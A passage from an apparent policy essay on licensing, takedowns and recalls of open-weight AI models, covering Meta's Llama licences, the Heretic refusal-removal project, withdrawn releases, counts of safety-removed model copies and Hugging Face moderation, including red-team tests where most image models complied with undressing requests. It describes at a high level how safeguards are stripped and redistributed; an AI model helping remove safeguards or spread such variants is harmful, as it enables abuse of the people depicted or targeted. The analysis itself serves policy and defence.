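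Meta kept the naming rule in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, but at least one of its newer models is released without it. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a smaller model released in August 2026, lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no naming rule, and it grants trademark rights only as needed to describe where the work came from. On 15 October, Meta released a much larger open-weight model under a new "Muse Model License". The announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions limited commercial terms but no naming rule, so it is unclear whether derivatives of that model must carry the Muse name.

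### What a new name changes

Renaming works well when the harm comes from a mistake about who made something. People who install Nextpad++ have much less reason to think that Ho wrote it or to send him their bug reports. But renaming doesn't change the program. If Fedora had renamed its build of OBS Studio, recording would still have failed, though fewer people would have blamed OBS.

Misdirected blame can be harder to notice with models, because a badly prepared copy may give poor answers without crashing. Meta warns that when Muse Glimmer runs out of room for its reasoning, it returns no answer and no error message, so a person testing it may record this as a wrong answer. Earlier compressed copies also contained a faulty template that could insert conflicting instructions into the prompt. A stranger's conversion could easily have similar faults, and its users would probably conclude that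 Meta had made a bad model. If the file were labeled with the name of whoever converted it, users would at least know whom to ask.

Renaming achieves much less for safety-removed variants. Many modifiers advertise the change, so most people who download such a model presumably know that the original developer did not make it that way. A new name also does not restore the removed safeguards. It could spare the developer some bad publicity when somebody misuses the model, but it could also make the variant harder to trace.

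Developers can avoid most of that loss by asking modifiers to state the original model and version in the description and choose a different name for the variant. Meta's licence already requires people who distribute a Llama derivative to display "Built with Llama" on a related page or in the documentation. That notice gives some of the same information as the prefix and is less likely to make readers think Meta made the model.

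A different name would probably most help organisations that adopt a fine-tune in good faith. A hospital may be more inclined to run its own safety tests on a model with an unfamiliar name than on one it thinks is Meta's. This is a guess, as nobody seems to have measured how much names influence such choices.

The outcome also depends on whether the modifier has a reason to cooperate. Fedora, Debian and Letov were easy to identify and wanted to keep distributing the software openly. Someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed from an anonymous account has less to lose by ignoring a complaint, and can satisfy it by editing the title without changing the weights.

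## Enforcing licence terms

A developer who objects to what a modified version does, and not only to its name, may try to enforce the licence. Open-source licences let developers require credit, and some also require modifiers to share their source code, but they do not let developers forbid particular uses. Many open-weight licences do forbid some uses, although these bans are harder to enforce because courts have not settled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

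### What open-source licences can require

The MIT licence lets people "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice. GPL-2.0, the Linux kernel's licence, requires anyone who distributes a built program to supply the source code, keep the notices and release modified versions under the same licence. The AGPL, HedgeDoc's licence, also requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the source code.

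The duties in a licence limit what a developer can win by enforcing it. If a company runs a modified HedgeDoc on its website and keeps the changes to itself, HedgeDoc's developers can demand the source. Once the company publishes it, they have no further complaint under the licence. They can read the changes and merge any they like, but the company can keep running its version even if they dislike it. They can try to make the company stop running it only if the company refuses to comply.

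A developer's threat to sue over broken licence terms rests on copyright. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court considered the case of a company that had copied files from an open-source model railway program without the authors' names and notices. The court held that keeping the notices was a condition of the permission to copy. Someone who ignores such a condition has no permission, so the developer can sue for copyright infringement and ask a court to order them to stop. If the duty had been only a promise, the developer could have sued only for breach of contract, and it is hard to prove a financial loss on software that costs nothing.

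The Open Source Definition, the standard that the Open Source Initiative applies to licences, excludes any licence that discriminates against particular people or fields of activity. A developer whose licence bans military use, for instance, can still publish the code but cannot correctly call the licence open source.

Without this rule, each of the thousands of packages by different people in a Linux system could have its own list of forbidden uses, and redistributors and users would have to comply with all of them. They would also depend on how each developer interpreted words like "military" or "disinformation". The Free Software Foundation, which promotes users' freedom to run and change software, also objects to such restrictions on principle. When it rejected the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025, it complained that the terms purport to give licensors powers that only elected governments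 should exercise, through lawmaking, according to Slashdot's *FSF*.

In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative calls on developers to challenge Meta's "open washing". A participant in a forum thread with the same title quoted a clause from the Llama 4 licence that withholds rights in the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. That clause alone would make the licence fail the Open Source Definition.

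### Three kinds of model licence

Some model developers use a permissive software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Others write their own, as Meta did for Llama, or choose a responsible-AI licence, which lists forbidden uses. Responsible-AI licences that also allow people to modify and redistribute the model are called OpenRAIL.

The table compares the main clauses. The Llama column follows the Llama 3.1 licence as reproduced by CrowdStrike, a security company. The OpenRAIL column follows the licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

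| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 | OpenRAIL (Stable Diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Illegal uses and those in Meta's use policy | Those on a list attached to the licence |
| What redistributors must pass on | The notices and licence text; under Apache, also a note in each changed file | The agreement, an attribution notice and a "Built with Llama" label | The licence, the notices and the same use restrictions, as binding terms |
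| When permission ends | Under Apache, patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete Llama; permission also ends if the user sues claiming that Llama infringes their rights | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the model |
| Remote restriction or updates | No clause | No clause | The developer may restrict misuse remotely and update the model; users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version |

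A permissive licence gives the developer no claim against a modified version merely because its safeguards were removed. Anyone may remove the safeguards from Muse Glimmer, Meta's Apache-licensed model, and publish the result if they keep the notices and mark the files they changed. Meta could still object to a misleading name.

A list of forbidden uses may not help either. Stable Diffusion's list covers what people do with the model, such as harming children or spreading false information to hurt someone. A person who only removes a model's refusals and uploads the modified version may not have done any of these things. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 deals with this by also prohibiting the deliberate removal of safety measures. Without a term like that, a developer would have to find out how people later used the variant, which is difficult when most variants run on private machines.

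OpenRAIL goes furthest in binding later users. People who publish a derivative may choose their own licence for it, but that licence must include OpenRAIL's use restrictions. Llama's licence instead requires redistributors to pass on Meta's agreement. People who receive Llama inside a finished product are exempt from the rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, but the use policy still applies to them.

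Some responsible-AI licences forbid modification altogether. ccBT, for example, adds a responsible-AI licence to GPL-2.0. The added licence bans discriminatory and military uses, among others, and does not permit people to distribute the program or create derivatives, both of which GPL-2.0 expressly permits. Someone who wanted to fork ccBT would have trouble working out which licence to follow and would probably have to ask its developers.

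The Llama 3.1 licence requires modifiers to delete Llama after a breach, but it is unclear whether this covers their modified versions. Modifiers own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. But fine-tuning can slightly change every number in a model, so nobody can separate Meta's part from the modifier's. Meta could reasonably argue that the whole derivative contains Llama and must be deleted. A modifier who had retrained the model heavily might dispute this, and the licence gives no test for deciding.

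OpenRAIL's clause on remote restriction permits the developer to intervene, but the developer also needs a technical means of doing so, which does not exist when a model runs offline. The duty to use the latest version may influence companies whose lawyers read the licence, but someone who prefers the old version can ignore it with little chance that the developer will find out.

### The notice after the first LLaMA leaked

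In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted them online. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, OpSec Online, a company acting for Meta, asked the site to cut off access to LLaMA and to take action against the account holder (Meta, 2023).

The notice named one repository, llama-dl. The sender wrote that they had looked at a representative number of its forks and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. Because the network of forks contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in it, including the original.

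One notice from Meta's agent led GitHub to remove many forks, because GitHub keeps a record of which repositories are forks of another. The notice could not reach separate uploads or copies on other sites, which that record leaves out. GitHub may also have removed some forks that did not infringe, since Meta's agent claimed to have reviewed only a sample.

Meta was vague about what it owned. It identified LLaMA by linking to a blog post, without distinguishing the weights from the code, and called itself the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights". It also accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of the material, so it did not have to allege that the weights themselves were on the site.

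GitHub had little reason to question any of this, because US law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it acts promptly on a valid notice. The host does not have to decide first whether the copyright claim is sound. An account holder can object, but then risks being sued. A developer can therefore get copies of its weights taken down on a doubtful copyright claim, as long as nobody with money and patience contests it.

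### Whether weights have copyright

Copyright protects works that people create, and in the United States it requires at least a little originality. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory, and held that the labour of compiling them made no difference. Opponents of copyright in model weights can similarly argue that the weights are set by an automatic procedure, not a person, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. They can also argue that the cost of training is as irrelevant as the labour of compiling the directory.

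A developer could argue that copyright protects a model's weights because they result from people's choices about the data, the model's structure and the aims of the training. It might compare the weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though no human wrote its numbers directly. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result. Training draws mostly on other people's writing, and the developers cannot predict the resulting numbers. The argument against copyright seems stronger, at least in the United States, though a judge could easily be persuaded that so much deliberate design deserves protection.

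The law may also differ between countries. The European Union has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment and not only originality, but it is unclear whether a set of weights counts as a database. The code and documentation that come with a model are easier to protect, so a modifier who copies them along with the weights may infringe copyright even if anyone is free to copy the weights.

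Meta's lawyers seem to have allowed for uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights. The Llama 3.1 licence grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", and people accept it by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. If a court found no copyright in the weights, Meta could still try to enforce the licence as a contract.

A contract claim would work against far fewer people than a copyright claim. Copyright applies to anyone who copies a work, whether or not they agreed to anything, while a contract normally binds only the people who made it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's site is probably bound, but someone who downloaded a derivative from a stranger may never have seen the agreement. US courts generally want evidence that a person had fair notice of the terms. In the second case, Meta would have to rely on the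 clause that treats use as acceptance, which is weaker evidence of consent than a click.

Even if the modifier had agreed to the licence, Meta would have to identify them and sue in California, where the licence gives the courts exclusive jurisdiction. Meta would also have trouble proving a financial loss, because it gives the model away. A court might order the modifier to delete their copies, but the order would not normally bind other people who had already downloaded them. Copyright takedown law does not require a host to act on a breach of contract, though the host's own rules may allow it to.

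### Losing the terms along the way

CrowdStrike follows Meta's terms carefully. Its legal notices page displays "Built with Llama", the attribution notice and the whole agreement, so customers can read there what the licence requires.

That page still lacks Meta's use policy, which the licence incorporates only by giving a web address at llama.com. In August 2026 Meta changed the licence's links to point to its developer site, without changing the substantive terms, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Earlier copies of the agreement, including CrowdStrike's, still give the old address. If that address stops working, people who receive those copies will know that some uses are forbidden but won't be able to look up which ones. A developer could avoid this by including the policy in the licence file, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with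 their list of forbidden uses.

Many modifiers take less care than CrowdStrike, and the maker of CyberXP_Agent left out even the required "Llama" prefix. The same clause requires modifiers to use the prefix and to pass on a copy of the licence, so a modifier who overlooks one may well overlook the other, though the missing prefix does not prove that the licence is missing too.

Licence terms can be lost each time someone redistributes a model. Repackaged copies of models with their safeguards removed are common, so many users probably get a copy that at least two people have changed. If the first person left out the licence agreement, the person who later compressed the file may not know it existed. That person could still be infringing copyright, if copyright protects the weights. But a contract claim gets weaker each time the model is passed on, because Meta has to show that someone accepted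 terms they may never have received.

### Meta's notice to Heretic

Heretic is a free program that removes refusals from open-weight models. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The newspaper's journalists used it to remove Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Google said this was a known technical challenge for all open models and pointed to its safety tests before release. Meta declined to comment.

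In the same month, a firm representing Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project then removed every Llama derivative from its own weight repositories and announced a mirror of its source code on Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany, with more mirrors to follow. The project was also working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one company.

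In an ungracious statement, as described in AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project noted that Llama ranked behind 168 models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, and that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it had made Llama. The AI-RADAR and Techyon accounts are both second-hand, and Techyon reports the statement's sarcastic last line, about keeping AI "culturally appropriate", as though the project meant it, so the finer details need some caution.

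Neither side appears to have published the notice, and its legal grounds are not publicly known. In 2023 Meta could claim that nobody had permission to distribute LLaMA without its written consent. The later Llama licences let anyone modify and redistribute the models, so Meta would presumably have had to say which term Heretic had broken. It might have relied on the use policy, a missing attribution notice or the wrong model name. Other modifiers could add a missing attribution notice in a few minutes, whereas a ban on removing safety measures would rule out every model that Heretic produces from Llama.

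Heretic's compliance doesn't settle the question, because a small volunteer project has good reasons to avoid a lawsuit with Meta even if it expects to win, particularly over models it considers second-rate. It could give up its copies of Llama and continue working with other developers' models.

According to AI-RADAR, Heretic removed derivatives from the repositories it controlled, which would not include derivatives that other users had made and uploaded. The program itself, the most important part of the project, also remained available after the notice. It is a tool for changing models and does not need to contain any of Meta's weights, so Meta would have a much weaker claim against it. Anyone who kept a copy of the program could download Llama from an official source and make the same derivative again, as the journalists had done.

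In a public discussion of its infrastructure, the Heretic Project said it was "under attack" and blamed growing "authoritarian attitudes towards AI", without mentioning Meta. It rated its own position as poor. The Codeberg mirror was read-only, and almost all its models were on Hugging Face, apart from a few that people had copied to ModelScope, a Chinese site. Only Weidmann could approve changes to the code. The project later put its official releases on IPFS, a network in which many computers can store the same file, and asked users to help keep them there. Each release was only 200 to 300 kilobytes.

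These preparations may have been the notice's most lasting effect, although the project had other reasons to worry about losing its hosts. Meta got the repositories it named taken down, but the program became harder for anyone to remove. A developer who plans to send such a notice can expect the recipient to make copies before asking about the legal grounds.

There is no sign that the notice reduced demand. Weidmann later said that models altered with Heretic had been downloaded more than 100 million times on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a heise report. This figure and the earlier 13 million are both his own, and he may have counted them differently. They also cover models from many developers, so downloads of Llama derivatives could have fallen while the total rose.

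The project closed on 28 November 2026. Weidmann died at around the same time, and police found him at his home in Bhopal, India, the next evening. No public information connects the closure with Meta's notice six months earlier.

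## Withdrawing a release and removing copies from hosting sites

A developer can always delete its own release. It can also ask hosting sites to take down copies uploaded by others, as Meta did in its notices about Llama. In a recall, the developer also tries to have users' existing copies deleted or replaced. Recalls often work for ordinary software, but developers who tried to withdraw open-weight models have mostly managed to remove only the official page.

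### How a software recall works

A maintainer who discovers a serious flaw in the latest version of a library first marks that version as withdrawn. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, a maintainer can "yank" a version, and installers then skip it unless a project specifies that exact version. Yanking does not affect copies that people have already installed. The yanked file stays online because deleting it would break other people's programs. In 2016 a programmer deleted left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package, and thousands of projects that depended on it stopped building.

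The maintainer then issues a fixed version with a higher version number than the flawed one, because update tools normally install only higher-numbered versions. After a programmer discovered the xz backdoor in March 2024, Debian went back to older code but published it as "5.6.1+really5.4.5" so that users' machines would accept it as an update. Such a fix does not reach forks until their developers copy it across. It also does not reach programs that bundle their own copy of the library.

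The maintainer then warns users, usually with a security advisory that lists the affected versions. Many companies run scanners that compare such lists with the components in their own software. The scanners mostly match names and version numbers, so they can miss a renamed fork or files pasted into another program.

Finally, the maintainer relies on updates to replace the flawed version. Browsers, phones and many servers install them automatically. The flawed version remains on computers without a network connection, on devices whose makers no longer supply updates, and on those whose users have switched updates off. The recall still succeeds for most people because they want the fix, or at least don't mind it.

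Model developers can also post a warning on a model's page, delete the page or publish a corrected model, but these steps reach fewer copies than they do with software. Programs that run models on personal computers generally don't replace a file when its maker publishes a new one, and few organisations scan their machines for withdrawn weights. Someone who downloaded a repackaged copy from another account may never visit the developer's page. Correcting a model can also mean training it again, which costs far more than changing a few lines of code.

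### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024, researchers in Microsoft's Beijing group announced WizardLM-2, a family of chat models in three sizes. The team described the largest as the best open model in its own tests of highly complex tasks. That model was a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral AI, so Microsoft had itself modified another company's model.

Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised on 16 April, explaining that it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. The team said it was completing the test quickly. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down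 AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* mentions a download link on the WizardLM Discord channel and gives no date for an official re-release.

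OctoAI, which ran models for paying customers, put the largest WizardLM-2 model on its servers almost as soon as Microsoft announced it. It kept the model running after the withdrawal, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI noticed that the withdrawal had increased demand, because people on Reddit assumed the model was toxic and wanted to try it.

OctoAI then had Vijil, a testing company, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to WizardLM-2 and two Mixtral models and measured how often the answers were acceptable. The published overall rates were 98.33% for WizardLM-2, 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was based on, and 92.93% for Mistral's older instruction-trained model.

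The last of these totals can't be right as an average, because the older model scored at least 95.4% in every category. Weighting the categories by their number of prompts gives almost the same score for both models, about 98.6% for the older model and 98.9% for WizardLM-2. OctoAI also had a commercial reason to hope for a good result. Still, the category scores don't suggest that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, and it did much better than the model it was made from. Toxicity is only one kind of harm, so passing Vijil's test would not necessarily have satisfied Microsoft's board.

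This failed recall therefore seems to have done little harm, but only because the model turned out to be fairly ordinary. If the missed test had revealed a serious danger, Microsoft would have had no better way to reach the people who held copies. By withdrawing the model, Microsoft did signal to careful companies that it had not approved the release, but OctoAI kept the model online despite knowing this.

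### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Several organisations helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, and in 2022 two of them disagreed about who could release its next version. Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, and Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down.

julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, wrote on behalf of Hugging Face that Stability had called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face had no knowledge of any agreement between the companies. It marked the model's rights as disputed, left the files online while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both sides to explain themselves in public.

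Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He described the model as a continuation of research by Runway and a university in Munich, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

Some people in the thread suspected that Stability had been holding the model back until it could prevent sexual images of celebrities. Others accused Runway of keeping the Stable Diffusion name to benefit from Stability's reputation. Another commenter pointed out that version 1.5 continued the training of earlier versions, whose licence gave everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to distribute derivatives. A private contract between the companies might still have forbidden Runway to publish the model. But by the time anyone could have settled that, users already had copies and a licence that appeared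 to let them keep those copies.

The model was taken down two years later, for a different stated reason. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to child sexual abuse images. The nonprofit behind LAION withdrew the index immediately. Eight months later it released a version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" trained on the old index.

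At the end of August 2024, Runway removed the version that Stanford had identified as the most popular for making explicit images. Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. Given the timing, child safety may have played a part, but Runway didn't say so, and it may really have planned to retire old models.

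Runway's explanation that it had retired an old model gave people no particular reason to delete their copies. If Runway had told users that the model's training data included abuse images, companies, at least, might have stopped using it.

A copy was back on Hugging Face by 7 September, about nine days after the removal, under an account called stable-diffusion-v1-5. The account had one member and described its contents as "legacy deprecated" models. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. These are probably monthly figures, since a running total cannot fall. They suggest that the model remained in heavy use more than a year after Runway withdrew it, although they don't count individual people. ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, described another copy as an "archival re-upload" of the model that Runway had taken down.

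The removal mostly affected programs that fetched the model from Runway's address. In 2025 the user aki0327 got an error from the old page, assumed the licence agreement was the problem, and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Someone replied that Runway's repository no longer existed and recommended the copy with the same content. A software registry would have avoided the confusion by leaving a notice at the old address. It might also have let Runway point users to a safer model.

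LAION could correct its index more easily than Runway could have corrected its model, because LAION only had to delete the bad links and publish the rest. Nobody can remove the effect of particular images from a finished model so simply, and the reliable way to correct version 1.5 would have been to retrain it on the cleaned data. Newer image generators existed by then, so there was little commercial reason to pay for retraining.

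### How many copies 10a Labs found

WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were official releases that people copied because their developers had withdrawn them. Variants with safeguards removed spread even when no release has been withdrawn. The 10a Labs study indicates roughly how many copies a developer or host would have to remove.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 English, Chinese and Japanese search terms. They also collected everything from 15 accounts already known for models with their safeguards removed. This produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted, discarding 30% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 held original models with their safeguards removed, 8,164 held repackaged copies, and the rest held merged models or harmful training datasets.

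At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of the three takes requests from users. Only 24% of the producers also repackage models, so most copies come from people who had no part in removing the safeguards.

A similar search of GitHub narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use or recommend such a model. The study classes 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the safeguards being absent. The last category is broad, and only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. The rest are classed as "ambiguous", meaning people could use them for good or ill. Together, the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average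 of seven each, so many of them probably have few users besides their authors.

All these numbers depend on GPT-5's classifications. No one checked a sample by hand or measured how many of GPT-5's selections were wrong or how many relevant repositories it missed. If one in ten of the 11,635 originals and copies were wrong, the true number in that group would be about 10,500. Including repositories that the search terms missed would raise the total. Collecting everything from 15 prolific accounts may also make the supply look more concentrated than it is, because the search was more likely to miss people who uploaded one model under an unusual name.

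Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a similar number by another method. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face were related through training data, merging and compression. They started with 1,218 models already known to lack safeguards, used software to label others according to these relationships, and ended with 11,598. All 84 models in a random sample they tested lacked safeguards, which suggests that at most about 4% of the full list is wrong. The test did not measure how many models the method missed.

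The two totals measure different things, however. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral's original 7B base model, which alone had over 19 million downloads. The agreement between 11,598 and 11,635 is therefore mostly a coincidence. Their finding that 33% of the models had also spread to five other hosting sites is better evidence, because a takedown on Hugging Face would not remove those copies.

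### What a takedown would remove

The figures from 10a Labs allow a rough estimate of the effects of different takedowns on Hugging Face. The table counts 11,635 repositories, including both originals and repackaged copies.

| Whose repositories the host removes | Repositories removed | Share of 11,635 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading producer of originals | 192 | 1.7% | About 1,800 copies of that producer's models, made by others |
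| Every producer of originals | 3,471 | 30% | All 8,164 repackaged copies |
| The three largest repackagers | 4,205 | 36% | All 3,471 originals and 3,959 copies |

Removing the leading producer's 192 originals would leave more than nine times as many copies online, and most people with an ordinary computer would have chosen those copies anyway. A developer who sends a notice about only the original model can therefore expect it to remain almost as easy to get.

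Closing the three accounts would remove 4,205 repositories (2,905 + 936 + 364), more than removing every original from over a thousand producers would. The share of distinct models that disappeared could be well below the 36% share of repositories, because other accounts may have compressed the same originals. Every original would also still be online, and compressing one again takes far less skill than removing its safeguards did. For people willing to do the conversion themselves, the share of models lost could therefore be close to zero.

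New uploads would also replace the removed repositories fairly soon. In early 2026 people were adding between 879 and 1,077 such repositories a month, which would produce 4,205 new ones in four to five months. Replacement would take somewhat longer than that, because the same three accounts contributed part of the monthly total. Another repackager might also take over their requests.

One of the three accounts, which had 936 copies, was no longer on Hugging Face when 10a Labs published its study. 10a Labs gives no reason, and the owner may have deleted it. The researchers write that its models persist as copies elsewhere. That seems likely, but they don't report checking how many of the 936 have a substitute, which would have been the most direct test of their argument.

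Closing a whole account can also remove a lot of harmless work. The smallest of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, and the study counts only 364 of them, or about 1.4%, as safety-removed copies. The study gives the share as 6%, which doesn't match those figures. A host that wanted to keep the other models would have to remove the 364 one by one and watch for new ones.

Hugging Face may not be the best place to intervene, either. Of the GitHub applications, 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of modified models, and the researchers attribute this mainly to Dolphin's presence in Ollama's own catalogue. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise started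 before Heretic made it much easier to remove models' safeguards, and it coincided with improvements to Ollama.

The timing suggests that convenience influences how many people build on these models, though it doesn't prove that Ollama caused the increase. A host can make the models less convenient to get without finding every copy. If Ollama removed a few popular entries, determined developers would download the files elsewhere, but some of the people who had picked Dolphin because Ollama listed it would presumably use whatever replaced it.

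### What the hosts' rules prohibit

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, private information published without permission, and content that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The company emphasizes consent, which its *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes as a way to respect both what users see and how others represent them.

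According to ConductAtlas's summary, Hugging Face's policy requires users to take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that people could use to make child abuse material or pro-terror content. Another clause lets Hugging Face restrict content outside the listed categories, case by case, when new risks from machine learning appear. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria and does not require Hugging Face to notify the uploader.

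Anyone with a Hugging Face account can report a repository. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The dispute between Runway and Stability became public this way. Hugging Face may then ask the uploader to change the content, or it may lower the content's ranking, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, remove the content or suspend the account, according to the policy text quoted by ConductAtlas. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company's legal department.

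Removing a language model's refusals does not clearly place it in any of the listed categories. Lin and colleagues nonetheless treat uploading such a model as a violation of the policy, and write that Hugging Face intervenes only after a user reports it. The open-ended clause would probably allow the company to remove these models. But many of them have names that mention the change, so Hugging Face could easily find them, and it seems to have decided to leave most of them alone. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the company's approach as weighing the tensions in each context, in discussion with its users.

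GitHub has a narrower rule on AI tools. It prohibits projects that are designed for, or encourage, making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Staff consider the context, including how a project is configured and marketed. A general tool for removing refusals would not obviously break this rule, because it isn't designed for any of these purposes in particular, but it might if its documentation recommended using it to make violent extremist propaganda.

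This helps explain how GitHub could host hundreds of applications that 10a Labs calls malicious. Hacking and fraud are not among the three purposes in the AI rule. GitHub's separate malware rules allow security research, so a tool that its author labels a penetration-testing aid is hard for outsiders to judge.

### How the rules work in practice

Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. It removed several models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. One of the company's founders justified a removal partly by citing the company's ban on impersonation without consent, which would also apply to Biden, and partly by citing the terms of another piece of software, which he said ruled out political purposes. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which the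 company called "regrettable", so the removals looked to some people like an attempt to please the Chinese government. They may instead have had a more ordinary cause, such as users reporting only the Xi models.

In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger host.

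For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer asked Hugging Face about models of this kind, including some of teenage celebrities. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and invited the journalists to report any they knew of. She did not answer when they asked whether the company searched for it proactively. Relying on reports works badly for sexual images of real people, because the people depicted may not know that the model exists, though it may be reasonable for a mislabelled dataset.

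In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European research group, examined tools that undress people in photographs. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), focused on Hugging Face's Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model without installing it. The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these image and video Spaces checked their output for prohibited content, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded.

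The researchers then tested nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, plainly worded request to undress them. Seven of the nine complied. The researchers tested the underlying models directly, although some later accounts describe these as tests of nine Spaces.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, described as ordinary image editors, and recorded what people asked for over one week. The Spaces returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Among those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

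These percentages may not hold for image-editing Spaces in general. The researchers ran only a few, for one week, and a second model classified the requests, with people checking a subset. Visitors who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, so one person could account for several entries. The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces for sexual use. That inference is plausible but unproven. Even if the true figure were half as large, running such tools with no checks would be difficult to defend.

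Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use and said it was working on it, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan cited both statements from press reports in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked the company to say by 20 August what it had tried, what had prevented it, and how many Spaces it had removed. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting service and the media regulator.

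On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added an account of a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. The company had objected to a different measure, checking every request as it arrives, so both it and AI Forensics may be right. Checking every request could be difficult when outside developers write the code for 1.5 million Spaces, but testing the popular ones once, and again when they change, is much less work.

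Removal also works better on a Space than on a file. Once Hugging Face shuts down a Space that runs on its own machines, nobody can use that page, although somebody can build another. Many people who use a model through a free web page would not know how to run it at home. A host that can review only some of its content should therefore start with the tools it runs itself.

### The case for hosting safety-removed models

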